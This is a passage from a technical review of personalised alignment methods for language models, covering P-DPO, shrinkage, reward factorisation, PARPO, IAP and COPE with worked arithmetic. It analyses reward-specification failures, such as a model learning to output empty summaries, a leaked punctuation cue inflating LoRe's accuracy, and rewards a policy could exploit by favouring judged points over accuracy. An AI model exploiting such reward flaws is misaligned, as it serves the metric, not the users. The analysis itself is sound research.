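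Real models have some protection because they do not learn each user's behaviour independently. Both terms train the same language-model weights and the same e₀, so what the model learns from everyone's choices carries over into its answers for each user. How much carries over depends on the size of the embeddings, the amount of data and the length of training, and no value of α guarantees the protection.

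The KL penalty, which DPO includes through β, also keeps the personalised policy near the reference model, but it becomes ineffective when a user's choices are perfectly consistent. The loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap between the two implied rewards grows, so no finite gap minimises it, whatever the value of β. Li and colleagues also give a version based on IPO, a related loss that has a fixed target for the gap and penalises overshooting it. That might solve the problem, but their experiments use only the DPO version.

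The same two-part loss can train a reward model instead of a policy. One network then gives any answer both a personal score and a generic score, which a developer could combine with a weight λ. Li and colleagues propose using the personal score alone, either to pick the best of several answers or to train a policy. Adding the generic score would help somewhat, but that score reflects the majority's taste and is not an independent check on quality.

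### The empty summaries

Li and colleagues' experiment on summary length shows how little the generic term can restrain the personalised answers. They overwrote the 23,299 training choices made by the ten busiest labellers in Reddit TL;DR, then trained a 6-billion-parameter summarising model on the altered data with α = 0.5. The model wrote nothing for the three labellers whose new choices always favoured the shorter summary.

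They had derived this result beforehand. If a user always picks the shorter summary, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference between the two scores, which makes the ideal summary empty. On 50 test posts, the trained model produced only the end-of-text marker for the three users. None of the training summaries was empty, so the model had extrapolated from shorter summaries to empty ones.

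With the generic embedding, the same model wrote long summaries, much like a model trained with ordinary DPO. The generic term had half the weight and worked as intended for unknown users, but the three users who liked short summaries still did not benefit.

The usual accuracy measure does not detect this failure, and was even higher for the three users who got empty summaries than for the other seven. On comparisons held out from training, the model's implied reward ranked the two summaries correctly 94% of the time for those three users, against 25% for ordinary DPO. For the other seven, it did so 89% of the time, against 75% for ordinary DPO.

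If a real person likes short summaries, their choices might never show how short is too short, because nobody offers them an empty summary to reject. A general reward would have to set that limit.

Whether the general reward prevents empty answers depends on the relative scales of the two rewards. Suppose r_g is 1 for a normal summary and 0 for an empty one, while r_u is higher by g for the empty one. The empty summary then gets the higher combined reward whenever λ is above 1/(1 + g), which is 0.5 if g = 1 and 0.1 if g = 9. Li and colleagues derive an infinite g, in which case the empty summary gets the higher combined reward at any λ above zero. A general reward therefore prevents empty answers only if something also limits how large the personal reward can get.

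An appendix to the paper compares only two values of α, 0.5 and 1.0. At α = 1.0, which removes the generic term, accuracy for the ten labellers rose from 91.0% to 93.5%. For labellers outside the training data, accuracy ended at about 55% with either value, but it fluctuated wildly during training at α = 1.0. Li and colleagues conclude that the generic term is necessary for a stable generic embedding.

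This fits the earlier interpretation of the loss, in which α mainly affects unknown users. However, the comparison does not cover the length or quality of the summaries, or small values such as α = 0.1, where any protection through the shared weights would be easiest to see.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed the shared part, e₀, from the users' embeddings and kept only the offsets. Accuracy fell to 88.9% and the model learned more slowly, so the shared part helps it learn individual tastes.

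### Win rates from model judges

On P-SOUPS, Li and colleagues treated each of the six simulated preferences as a user and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with P-DPO, without telling it what the preferences were. GPT-4 then compared its answers to 50 instructions with those of other models, judging each pair by the user's stated preference. The P-DPO model won an average of 91% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and 89% against the starting model. It also won 70% against the starting model with the user's preference written in its prompt, which is more impressive.

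The 91% is less impressive than it looks because the preferences come in opposed pairs, and ordinary DPO has to give both users in a pair the same answer. P-DPO won every comparison for the user who wanted concise answers but only 63% for the user who wanted very informative ones, probably because the ordinary model's answers were already long. The judge decided which answer better fitted a preference such as "unfriendly" or "concise", so a less accurate answer could win.

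The PRISM experiment used real people's choices, but its 6,431 training comparisons, spread over hundreds of participants, are fewer than P-SOUPS has for any single simulated user. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the answers in the role of each participant, using their profile and feedback. On 76 samples from 20 participants, three versions of P-DPO had win rates of 62 to 66% against ordinary DPO and 61 to 62% against the answers that participants had originally chosen.

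These figures are weak evidence. With 76 samples, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if every sample is independent. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so P-DPO could score above 50% without winning more often than it lost. Ten of the 20 participants were not in the training data, so the model used the generic embedding and their written profiles for them. Any advantage with these participants could not have come from learning their individual choices.

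A version that used only the learned embeddings, without written profiles, had a win rate of 51% on the same 20 participants and 65% on a larger sample of 256 conversation turns from 70 participants.

One of the paper's examples shows what such a judge can overlook. A participant who wanted the model to be a friendly listener wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. The answer chosen in the original dataset advised drinking responsibly and mentioned health problems. The P-DPO model's answer said that views differ between cultures and asked why the participant held this one. Li and colleagues call the first answer preachy and consider the second clearly better for this user. They may be right, but a general reward might have counted the health advice in the first answer's favour. None of their three experiments tested the personalised answers separately for factual accuracy, reasoning or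 safety.

### How the method has held up

Kirk and colleagues used P-DPO for the individually tuned model in PRISM-X. That experiment is the strongest test of the method so far because real users judged the answers. Their version mixes shared components and uses an embedding as long as ten word fragments. Ordinary DPO on pooled choices achieved about three quarters of P-DPO's 5.8-point gain in ratings over the untuned model. When participants chose one of these two fine-tuned models on the first reply, they picked P-DPO about 53% of the time. Its win rates were much higher in the original paper, where GPT-4o judged the answers, although the two set-ups differ.

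Some of the gain came from length. The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After adjusting for length, P-DPO kept a significant advantage over the untuned model, while ordinary DPO's advantage shrank more. This suggests that the embeddings probably captured more than a preference for longer answers.

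Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the gap between the two fine-tuned models was small because people tend to ask about the same subjects, so a model trained on pooled choices can partly infer a user's preferences from the prompt. If so, ordinary DPO already personalises a little, and comparing it with P-DPO understates the total benefit of adapting to users.

P-RLHF's learned embeddings do worse when each user supplies few choices. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) used them in reward models for 10,000 simulated users in groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two groups and eight comparisons per user, the reward model using these embeddings on the smaller of two base models predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, against 61.8% for a reward model that ignored the user. With four groups and 16 comparisons per user, the figures were 57.2% and 56.2%.

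Choi and colleagues reached 62.6% accuracy in the four-group test by linking users who had made similar choices and letting information pass between them. When they replaced the resulting embeddings with ones learned directly for each user and kept the rest of the model the same, accuracy fell to 56.8%, so the drop came from how the embeddings were learned. In the length experiment, each labeller had supplied more than 2,000 comparisons, which helps to explain why embeddings learned directly for each user worked so well there.

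With thousands of comparisons per user, the reward-model version remains a strong baseline, and it was the most accurate of the eight methods that Dong and colleagues compared. Other researchers have kept the split between a shared part and an individual part but moved it into the reward model's weights. One example is *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

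More recent work often personalises reward models in other ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that the most common approach is to supply a user's past comparisons as context, but they find that models use those comparisons poorly. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares its method with six personalised reward models but not with P-RLHF, perhaps because a person who joins after P-RLHF is trained has only the generic embedding, plus any written profile, until developers train an embedding for them.

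## How much weight one user's data can bear

P-DPO's user embeddings worked well when each labeller supplied thousands of comparisons, but helped little or not at all when each supplied eight or sixteen. How closely a model should follow a user's data therefore depends partly on how much the user has supplied. Statisticians handle this problem with shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on scarce data towards the average for the whole group.

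### The shrinkage rule

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much a user likes bullet points, as a single number θ. Across all users, θ has mean m and variance τ². Each time the user rates an answer, the developer observes θ plus random noise with variance σ². After n ratings, the noise in the user's average rating, ȳ, has variance σ²/n.

The developer can mix the user's own average with the population mean:

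estimate = w·ȳ + (1 − w)·m.

The noise in the ratings is unrelated to how unusual the user is, so the average squared error is

w²·σ²/n + (1 − w)²·τ².

The first term is the cost of trusting noisy ratings, and the second is the cost of treating the user as average. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w·σ²/n = (1 − w)·τ², so the best weight is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

If τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 1, a typical user differs from the population mean by about 0.2, and a single rating is typically off by about 1. Using the population mean alone gives an average squared error of 0.04, however many ratings there are.

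| Ratings (n) | Best weight on the user's own average | Error using only the user's average | Error using the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

With five ratings, relying on the user's own average is five times worse than ignoring it, and even the best mix improves only slightly on the population mean. The user's average and the population mean should get equal weight when n = σ²/τ², which is 25 ratings here. The spread between users, τ², matters as much as the amount of data. If τ² were 0.004, 50 ratings would get only the weight that five get in the table.

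The rule assumes that the developer knows m, τ² and σ², that the user's taste is stable, and that the ratings are unbiased and independent. Five ratings from one conversation on one topic aren't independent, so they carry less information than five independent ratings. The rule doesn't require normal distributions, but if θ and the noise are both normal, no other way of using the ratings gives a smaller average squared error.

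Choices between two answers carry less information than these ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between answers that differ by one unit on the trait is worth at most as much as a rating with a noise variance of 4. Reaching the same weight would therefore take at least four times as many choices as ratings.

Setting λ = w gives the best prediction of what a user likes if r_g is the average user's reward and r_u comes only from that user's data. If r_g also measures accuracy, λ has to reflect how much the user's taste should count against accuracy, which more data cannot determine. As n grows, w approaches 1 even for a user who consistently rewards false claims about a herbal remedy. Developers also need to check whether the method that produced r_u has already shrunk it, because using w as λ would then shrink it twice.

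### Users as weights on shared rewards

Real preferences have many dimensions, and a user with 20 comparisons cannot support a separate reward model. Reward factorisation reduces what the model has to learn about each person by writing the personal reward as

r_u(x, y) = w_u1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x, y).

The functions φ_1 to φ_K are the same for everyone, and only the K weights are specific to user u. One function might score brevity and another formality, although the functions are learned in training and come without labels. For a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates a handful of weights. Some methods instead use such weights to merge separately trained models.

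In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn the functions and the weights together from many users' choices. For each new user, their method, PReF, selects the pairs of answers for which its predictions are most uncertain, and the user picks the answer they prefer from each pair. With users simulated by language models, five of these choices were enough to beat a shared reward model. In a test with real people, the personalised answers won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers. The test with real people doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting the individual and how much from writing answers that people in general prefer, which accounted for most of the gain in PRISM-X.

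PReF also penalises large user weights, which shrinks them towards zero. A user with no data therefore gets a reward of zero for every answer, as if they had no preference between answers. Shrinking towards the population average would instead give a new user the preferences that most people share.

LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an existing reward model to turn each prompt x and answer y into a vector e(x, y). It learns a matrix V whose K columns are directions in the vector space, and user u's reward is e(x, y)ᵀ·V·w_u. The weights in w_u cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If one column rewards formality, LoRe can therefore represent a user who dislikes formality only if another column rewards informality.

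### Separating shared taste from personal deviation

A LoRe user's weights combine what everyone likes with what is particular to that user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by writing

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where all users share w̄ and the deviation δ_u belongs to user u. The weights can be negative. Training minimises

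the average of −log σ(r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)) + a·‖V·w̄‖² + b·(average of ‖V·δ_u‖² over users).

The penalty a limits the size of the shared reward, and b limits how far each user's reward can depart from it. A large b has the same effect as assuming a small τ² in the shrinkage rule. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves one reward model for everyone, so comparing it with the full model measures what the personal part contributes.

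Eldagla and colleagues applied this to 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, using embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly, and the decomposed model did about 3 percentage points better. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of held-out ones, so it had largely memorised the training data.

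The whole improvement came from the shared part. Removing the personal deviations changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. The change was also indistinguishable from zero at each of nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, so an excessive penalty does not explain it. The deviations also did not help the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons, for whom scarce data is an unlikely explanation. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the reward fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than the reward fitted to another user picked at random.

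The deviations were no more useful for new users. With the shared parts fixed, the researchers fitted a deviation for each of 60 users who were not in the training data. Fitting on five comparisons per user lowered accuracy by 1.24 percentage points, from 66.6% to 65.4%, and fitting on 50 lowered it by 0.53 points. The loss at five comparisons is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.29 points, so it is weak evidence of harm, but none of the four sample sizes improved accuracy.

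A well-tuned shrinkage rule should not perform worse than the population average in the long run, because it can set w close to zero. The shortfall may come from the training loss, which averages over comparisons while b stays fixed. If the researchers used the same loss for new users, five comparisons would pull the estimate away from the population average as strongly as 50.

### How far the null result reaches

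A method that finds no personal preferences may be unable to detect them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. A single shared reward predicted 52% of these users' held-out choices, while each user's own fitted reward predicted 91%.

In a second check, they kept PRISM's real answers but altered the embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. The method can therefore find personal preferences with as little data as PRISM provides, at least when those preferences are strong and simple. The weakest planted preference was half the size of the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. Real tastes may be weaker, and two exactly opposed groups are about the easiest pattern to find.

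Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences could exist in the real data. Their embeddings came from one model trained to score general quality, and that model may have discarded some of the stylistic details people differ on. The method also gives each user one set of weights for all prompts, so it would miss someone who wants brevity in work emails and detail in medical answers. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

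Also, accuracy changes only when a deviation reverses the predicted winner, so a model could learn that one user feels more strongly than another and still score the same. The null result is good evidence that this kind of personal reward adds nothing useful to predictions on these two datasets. It does not show that users want the same answers, and the researchers did not train a policy on the rewards.

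The same paper reports a bug in LoRe's released code that affects earlier evidence for LoRe. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation, and the test data contained the same clue. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly level with the original reward model. They say LoRe's developers confirmed privately that the bug had affected the published figures.

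### Gains that depend on the baseline

A personalised reward model can beat a weak shared model without learning anything useful about individuals. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several personalised methods with shared reward models trained on everyone's choices. The best shared model predicted 64.5% of choices on PRISM's full test set for new users. Among the personalised methods, PReF predicted 62.7%, PAL 62.5% and LoRe 56.5%.

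A second shared model, which averaged its score over every token of the answer, reached only 59.2%. PReF and PAL would have looked like clear improvements over it.

Personalisation did work on their version of Reddit TL;DR, which has simple two-way style preferences. LoRe reached 82.6% and PAL 87.0%, compared with 73.7% for the better shared model. The ten training users had about 2,100 comparisons each, and each new user had about 100. Under the shrinkage rule, the individual gets more weight when users differ widely and when data is plentiful, and both were probably true of this dataset.

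Rewards that better predicted users' choices did not reliably produce better text. Rezk and colleagues steered a language model with each reward during generation, adding a multiple of the reward to each candidate token's log-probability. They used the personal reward without a general one, so general quality depended on the underlying language model.

In one test, a model wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, and each title was scored by how many words it shared with the real one. LoRe's reward predicted 65.6% of preferences and the shared reward predicted 85.0%, but both gave an overlap score of 46.0 when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the titles. The score was 45.5 without any reward, and it rose to 48.9 when the prompt included similar examples of the researcher's past choices.

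This test is hard on reward models because they learn from complete answers but have to score unfinished ones as they are being written. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though a method designed to avoid it did no better. They also used small reward models (at most half a billion parameters) and had to modify PReF to score a single answer. Their results strongly support including a good shared baseline, but they don't show how the same personal rewards would perform in training.

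### Weights that reflect uncertainty

Lee and colleagues report a gain over a shared model on PRISM, with 61.8% for their method and 60.1% for the shared model. LoRe reached 60.0% and PAL 60.8%. Their method differs from LoRe mainly in estimating its uncertainty about each user.

The method turns each of the user's comparisons into a guess about their taste, with a mean and a variance, and averages the guesses in proportion to 1/variance. Suppose one comparison suggests a value of 1 with variance 0.25, and another suggests 0 with variance 1. Their weights are 4 and 1, so the combined estimate is 0.8, rather than the unweighted average of 0.5, and its variance is 0.2. Shrinkage also weights each source by its precision. The method then gives more weight, for that user, to the shared reward functions whose means and variances are closest to the user's.

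A second adjustment makes predictions more cautious when the shared reward functions disagree. If μ is the weighted average of their score differences between two answers and v is the weighted variance of those differences, the probability that the user picks the first answer is

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

Suppose a user's weight is split equally between two reward functions, one scoring the first answer higher by 3 and the other scoring the second higher by 1. Then μ = 1 and v = 4, and accounting for the variance lowers the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer from 0.73 to 0.65. The variance v measures disagreement between the functions, not a lack of data, so a user with plenty of comparisons and a settled liking for two conflicting styles still gets this cautious prediction.

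On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.084 with the shared model to 0.027. This improvement could matter more than 1.7 points of accuracy when a developer combines rewards, because an overconfident personal reward has widely spaced scores, which give it more influence than a developer would expect from its λ.

It is less clear that the accuracy gain came from knowing the individual user, because the method also uses a different loss and several reward functions instead of the shared model's one. Lee and colleagues removed five of its components in turn, but they never tested it with the same weights for every user. Eldagla and colleagues did run that kind of test, by setting the deviations to zero. Without the cautious loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model's, so personal weights were not enough by themselves.

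The gains were larger with PersonalLLM's simulated users. When their preferences were most diverse, the method reached 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for the shared model. LoRe, PAL and PReF all did worse than the shared model there.

### When differences between users help

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) notes that some studies find gains from personal data and others do not, and asks when such data should help in theory. The reward is factorised, and the system has to learn both the shared features and each user's weights. In every round, the system recommends answers, observes users' choices and refits the model. Kang measures failure by regret, the true reward a user loses when the system's top answer is not that user's best one.

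Kang's main theorem applies when users are diverse enough that their weights cover every direction of the shared features in which an error could change somebody's best answer. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without that diversity, Kang argues, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Suppose the features are brevity and formality. If some users care mainly about brevity and others mainly about formality, their choices reveal errors in both features. If everyone in the data cares only about brevity, their choices don't reveal errors in the formality feature. Such an error doesn't harm those users, which is why the condition concerns only errors that change a user's best answer. It could harm a new user who values formality, but the theorems cover only a fixed set of users.

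The claim that diversity is necessary appears weaker than the paper suggests. The theorems assume that every user has a clear best answer to every prompt, and they restrict the possible models to a compact set, which in effect rules out sequences of models whose limit lies outside it. Under these assumptions, models that give nearly identical scores almost always recommend the same answers. A serious error should therefore always show up in users' choices, so it is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail. Kang's result for learning from a fixed dataset does not list diversity among its assumptions.

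The evidence comes from simulations in which the rewards have exactly the assumed form. In the main simulation, ten users made about 40,000 choices each, and regret levelled off within the first half of the run. A typical PRISM participant made only 19 choices. The theory describes what a system can eventually learn, while the shrinkage rule is for deciding how far to trust a user's first few dozen choices.

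### How reliable learned personal rewards are

Even a reward model trained directly on human judgements of personalised answers predicts human ratings only weakly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked annotators whether they preferred a generic answer or one adapted to facts about a user. Reward models trained on these ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, compared with about 0.37 for the best general-purpose language model tested as a judge.

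Noisy ratings explain part of this, since the three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. But if the target was their average rating, an ideal predictor could still reach a correlation of about 0.77, by the standard formula for averaging several raters. The annotators were also judging on behalf of other people, so the study shows how hard it is to predict outsiders' views of good personalisation. A reward fitted to the user's own choices could do better or worse.

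Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem of recognising individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on this ability, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in all three domains. A 20-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 scored lower than the 7-billion version in each domain.

Errors of this size become more serious once a policy optimises the reward. In the shrinkage example, the noise in a five-rating average has a standard deviation of 0.45, more than twice the true spread between users. A policy that chooses among many styles by highest estimated score will tend to pick those whose scores are too high by chance. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on reward models that adapt quickly to new users, warns that a model trained only on one person's feedback may overfit and amplify extreme preferences.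 It suggests limiting how far personal rewards can move, or combining them with a shared safety model.

### Learning only the departure from a default

Instead of learning a complete reward for each user, a system can keep a fixed default score and learn only how the user departs from it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, do this for an AI agent that uses tools. Their method, FABLE, decides how the agent should act, such as whether to consult the earlier conversation, ask for missing information or give a short answer. It models the user's feedback on an action as

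default score − cost of the action + the user's personal departure.

The developer sets the first two terms in advance. After each interaction, FABLE subtracts them from the feedback and uses the remainder to update its estimate of the third term, the departure. The departure depends on features that different actions share, so a complaint about an unnecessary question also counts against asking questions in other situations.

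For a single feature, with normal noise and a starting estimate of zero, FABLE's update is the shrinkage rule. After n observations, the estimated departure is the average remainder multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). A new user therefore gets the default behaviour, and the system adapts as evidence accumulates. FABLE treats the user's stated preferences as a limited amount of evidence, which later feedback can override.

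Jin and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer-service tasks, where each artificial user wanted either concise answers or fuller explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, fit to that preference rose from 0.44 without the method to 0.72 with it. Most of this gain came from the information about the user that the system received at the start. A version that received this information but never learned from feedback scored 0.69, while one that learned from feedback without it scored 0.55. Under the shrinkage rule, feedback should contribute little when each run has only 20 learning tasks.

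The task success rate was 62.5% with FABLE and 60.8% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4.6 percentage points to a gain of 7.9, so FABLE could still cause a moderate loss of general ability.

The default score protects users from noisy estimates, but if a user keeps rewarding a bad action, that feedback eventually outweighs the default. FABLE therefore removes forbidden actions before it compares scores. Jin and colleagues point out that giving these actions a large penalty instead would not be safe, because FABLE explores by acting on randomly drawn estimates of the user's taste, and a high draw could still give a forbidden action the best score.

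## Sums, products and baselines in reinforcement learning

FABLE can remove forbidden actions in advance. A developer who trains the language model itself can't list every bad answer, so protection against them has to come from the training signal. Some recent systems add a measure of quality to a measure of user fit, some multiply the two, and some compare each personalised answer with an ordinary one.

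### Weighted sums

PARPO comes closest to the plain formula (1 − λ)·r_g + λ·r_u. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, designed it for AI agents that plan and use tools. Two users who make the same request may want different things, such as museums or anime for a day in Tokyo.

The agent makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a general reward and a personal reward. PARPO turns each reward into its own advantage and then adds them:

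A = w_g·A_g + w_u·A_u, so that λ = w_u / (w_g + w_u).

The general advantage A_g is the usual GRPO one, standardised within the group of attempts. The personal advantage is

A_u = (r_u − b) / s_u,

where s_u is a running estimate of how much this user's personal rewards have varied so far. The baseline b is usually the group's mean personal reward. Since the weights come in after the standardising, λ doesn't cancel when every attempt ties on the general reward.

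Dividing by s_u also stops training from magnifying trivial differences in fit. Suppose four attempts get personal scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and this user's scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.2. Standardising within the group would give the best attempt an advantage of 1.34, whereas PARPO divides by 0.2 and gives it 0.075. Training can still magnify trivial differences in the general reward, because A_g is calculated using the group's own standard deviation.

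Zhang and colleagues tested PARPO on ETAPP, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks for 16 invented users. A judge model scores each solution from 0 to 5 for personalisation, for proactivity (offering useful help beyond the request) and for procedure (solving the task correctly and efficiently). The total is the sum divided by 15. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training signal | Personalisation | Proactivity | Procedure | Total |
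|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards, full PARPO | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 | 0.771 |
| Personal reward only (λ = 1) | 3.77 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 0.720 |
| General reward only (λ = 0) | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.73 | 0.721 |
| Both rewards, no user history | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 | 0.725 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 0.723 |

This comparison of the two ends and one point in between is the closest PARPO comes to a sweep of λ. Zhang and colleagues don't give the values of w_g and w_u for the middle point.

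Surprisingly, training on the personal reward alone produced almost the same personalisation score as training on the general reward alone, so the table shows no trade-off between them. The two rewards may largely agree on these tasks. Mixing them helped a good deal in full PARPO but hardly at all without the user's history, which suggests that the scaling mattered more than the mixing.

Any single row is weak evidence, though. In the same set of tests, disabling the whole learned model of user preferences lowered the score by 0.010 points, while removing just one of its two halves lowered it by 0.052. That makes little sense unless scores vary a lot between training runs, and the figures have no error bars.

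The theoretical case for PARPO also applies only when a GRPO group mixes answers for different users. Zhang and colleagues prove that GRPO misjudges personalised answers because it compares each user's reward with an average over all users. In ordinary GRPO, however, every answer in a group responds to the same prompt, so if that prompt contains one user's profile, the group's mean reward is already an average for that user alone.

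A sum need not contain a general reward at all. Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, train a model to write down what the user is probably after before it answers. Someone who asks "Should I quit my job?" may want help comparing options, or may want to work out whether they are burnt out. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with λ, the reward for their method, IAP, is

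r = a·P − b·[d·S + max(0, P₀ − P)] − c·L.

P is the personal score, from 0 to 1, that a judge model gives an answer based on how well it covers a list of points this user wanted addressed. P₀ is the same score for a generic answer written by the starting model, and S measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. L is the number of tokens by which the list of guessed intentions exceeds a limit.

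The term max(0, P₀ − P) penalises an answer that serves the user worse than the generic one. Each point of P adds a + b to the reward below P₀ and a above it. The penalty gives a shortfall more weight relative to the other terms, but if two answers differ only in P, the one with the higher P gets the higher reward with or without the penalty.

The similarity penalty is more questionable. Suppose two answers both have P = 0.8, which beats the generic answer, but their similarity to the generic answer is S = 0.9 for the first and S = 0.6 for the second. The second wins by 0.3·b·d, and it would still win if its personal score were lower by less than 0.3·b·d/a. Some push away from boilerplate may be welcome in career advice, but when a question has one right answer, correct answers naturally resemble each other, and the penalty rewards moving away from them.

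A 50-token overrun incurs a length penalty of 50c, while P can never exceed 1, so c has to be tiny to keep the penalty from outweighing everything else.

Amirizaniani and colleagues trained six models on LaMP-QA, a benchmark of long-form questions that lists the points each user wants covered. IAP beat the strongest alternative by about 7.5% on average. The paper gives no values for a, b and c, and the researchers varied only b, by switching off the contrast with the generic answer. The contrast raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.06 for five of the models. For the sixth, the paper prints two different scores for the full method, so the gain is either 0.02 or 0.03.

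The contrast clearly had an effect, because without it two of the six trained models scored slightly below the same models with no personalised training (0.412 against 0.416, and 0.542 against 0.546). But the same judge model, using the same kind of list, produced both the training reward and the final score. A model that learned to cover the listed points at the expense of accuracy would score higher on this test, and nothing in the reward would discourage it.

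*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to set the weights. Its judge starts from three fixed criteria, including visual quality, and adds others to suit the prompt. For a video of people colliding, it might add physical plausibility. "Personalized" here means fitted to the prompt, not to the viewer, so this is only an analogy. But λ could also depend on the prompt, with a low value for a question about drug doses and a high one for a birthday poem.

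### Multiplying the rewards

Unlike a weighted sum, a product can stop a gain in fit from making up for a loss of quality in any single answer, if bad answers score zero for quality. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, use

r = c · s.

A judge model sets c to 1 if the answer does what the user asked and to 0 if it misses key points. The score s measures how well the answer suits the user. The reward is c × s, so an answer that misses key points gets 0 however well it suits the user.

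A product also works better than a group-normalised sum on prompts where every answer fails. The product gives all the answers a reward of zero, so the one the user prefers gets no advantage over the others.

A weakness of multiplying the two scores is that a complete answer also gets no reward if s is zero. In the sleep-remedy example, the accurate answer that this user finds too dry would get the same reward as the false one. COPE's scale makes such cases common. The simulated users score fit from 0 to 10, but training converts these scores to four grades, and anything from 0 to 2 becomes zero. Answers averaged only 2.69 before training, so many complete answers probably got no reward at first. Using c·(1 + s) would avoid this, since any complete answer would score higher than any incomplete one.

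Once every answer passes, c is always 1 and the reward is s. A thorough, carefully checked answer gets the same c as one that barely covers the request, so the general reward no longer helps to choose between them. In effect, λ has become 1. The threshold still deters the model from slipping back, because an incomplete answer would lose its whole reward. But c doesn't reward improvement beyond the threshold, and it doesn't protect qualities that the judge doesn't check, such as accuracy.

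The product also allows some trade-off between quality and fit across many answers. If a share p of answers is complete and those answers have an average fit of s̄, the average reward is p·s̄. With p = 0.99 and s̄ = 2.0, the average is 1.98. If a looser style raised s̄ to 2.4 but cut p to 0.85, the average would rise to 2.04, so training would favour the looser style even though 15% of its answers were incomplete.

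Cao and colleagues tested COPE with 256 simulated users, each with 17 areas of interest and four tasks per area. The model trained on three tasks from each area, or 51 interactions per user, and was tested on the fourth. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and each user had a learned embedding much like those in P-RLHF.

When users gave no feedback, the model predicted its own score, s, and trained on that. Cao and colleagues tested these predictions by generating two answers to each of a set of test prompts. On the 423 pairs where the user's grades differed, the model ordered the answers correctly 207 times, ordered them wrongly 78 times and gave them the same grade 138 times, so s was a rough guide to the user's grades.

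With feedback on half of the interactions, the average combined score (completeness times fit) rose from 2.36 to 4.69 out of 10. The share of complete answers rose from 0.78 to 0.99, and average fit across all answers rose from 2.69 to 4.73. Among complete answers alone, average fit rose from about 3.0 to 4.7 (the combined score divided by the share of complete answers), so the gain didn't come only from completing more tasks.

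The same arithmetic shows that incomplete answers had an average fit of only about 1.5 before training. Users mostly disliked the answers that the judge failed, so quality and fit rarely conflicted, and the experiment barely tested the threshold. Adding a summary of the user to the prompt, without training, raised completeness to 0.91. Either the summary helped the model do the task, or the judge counted some personalisation as part of completeness.

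Completeness rose quickly over the first 20 interactions and then levelled off near 1.0, while fit kept improving more slowly. So for more than half of the training, the reward was almost entirely personal.

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues checked whether this had damaged the model's general abilities:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.7 | 62.7 |
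| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.1 | 59.9 |

All of these changes are within one standard deviation, so there is no sign of a personalisation tax. The reason is less clear, because the short training, small learning rate and KL penalty may also have limited the changes. Cao and colleagues never trained a version on s alone, so we can't tell whether the completeness score helped prevent a tax.

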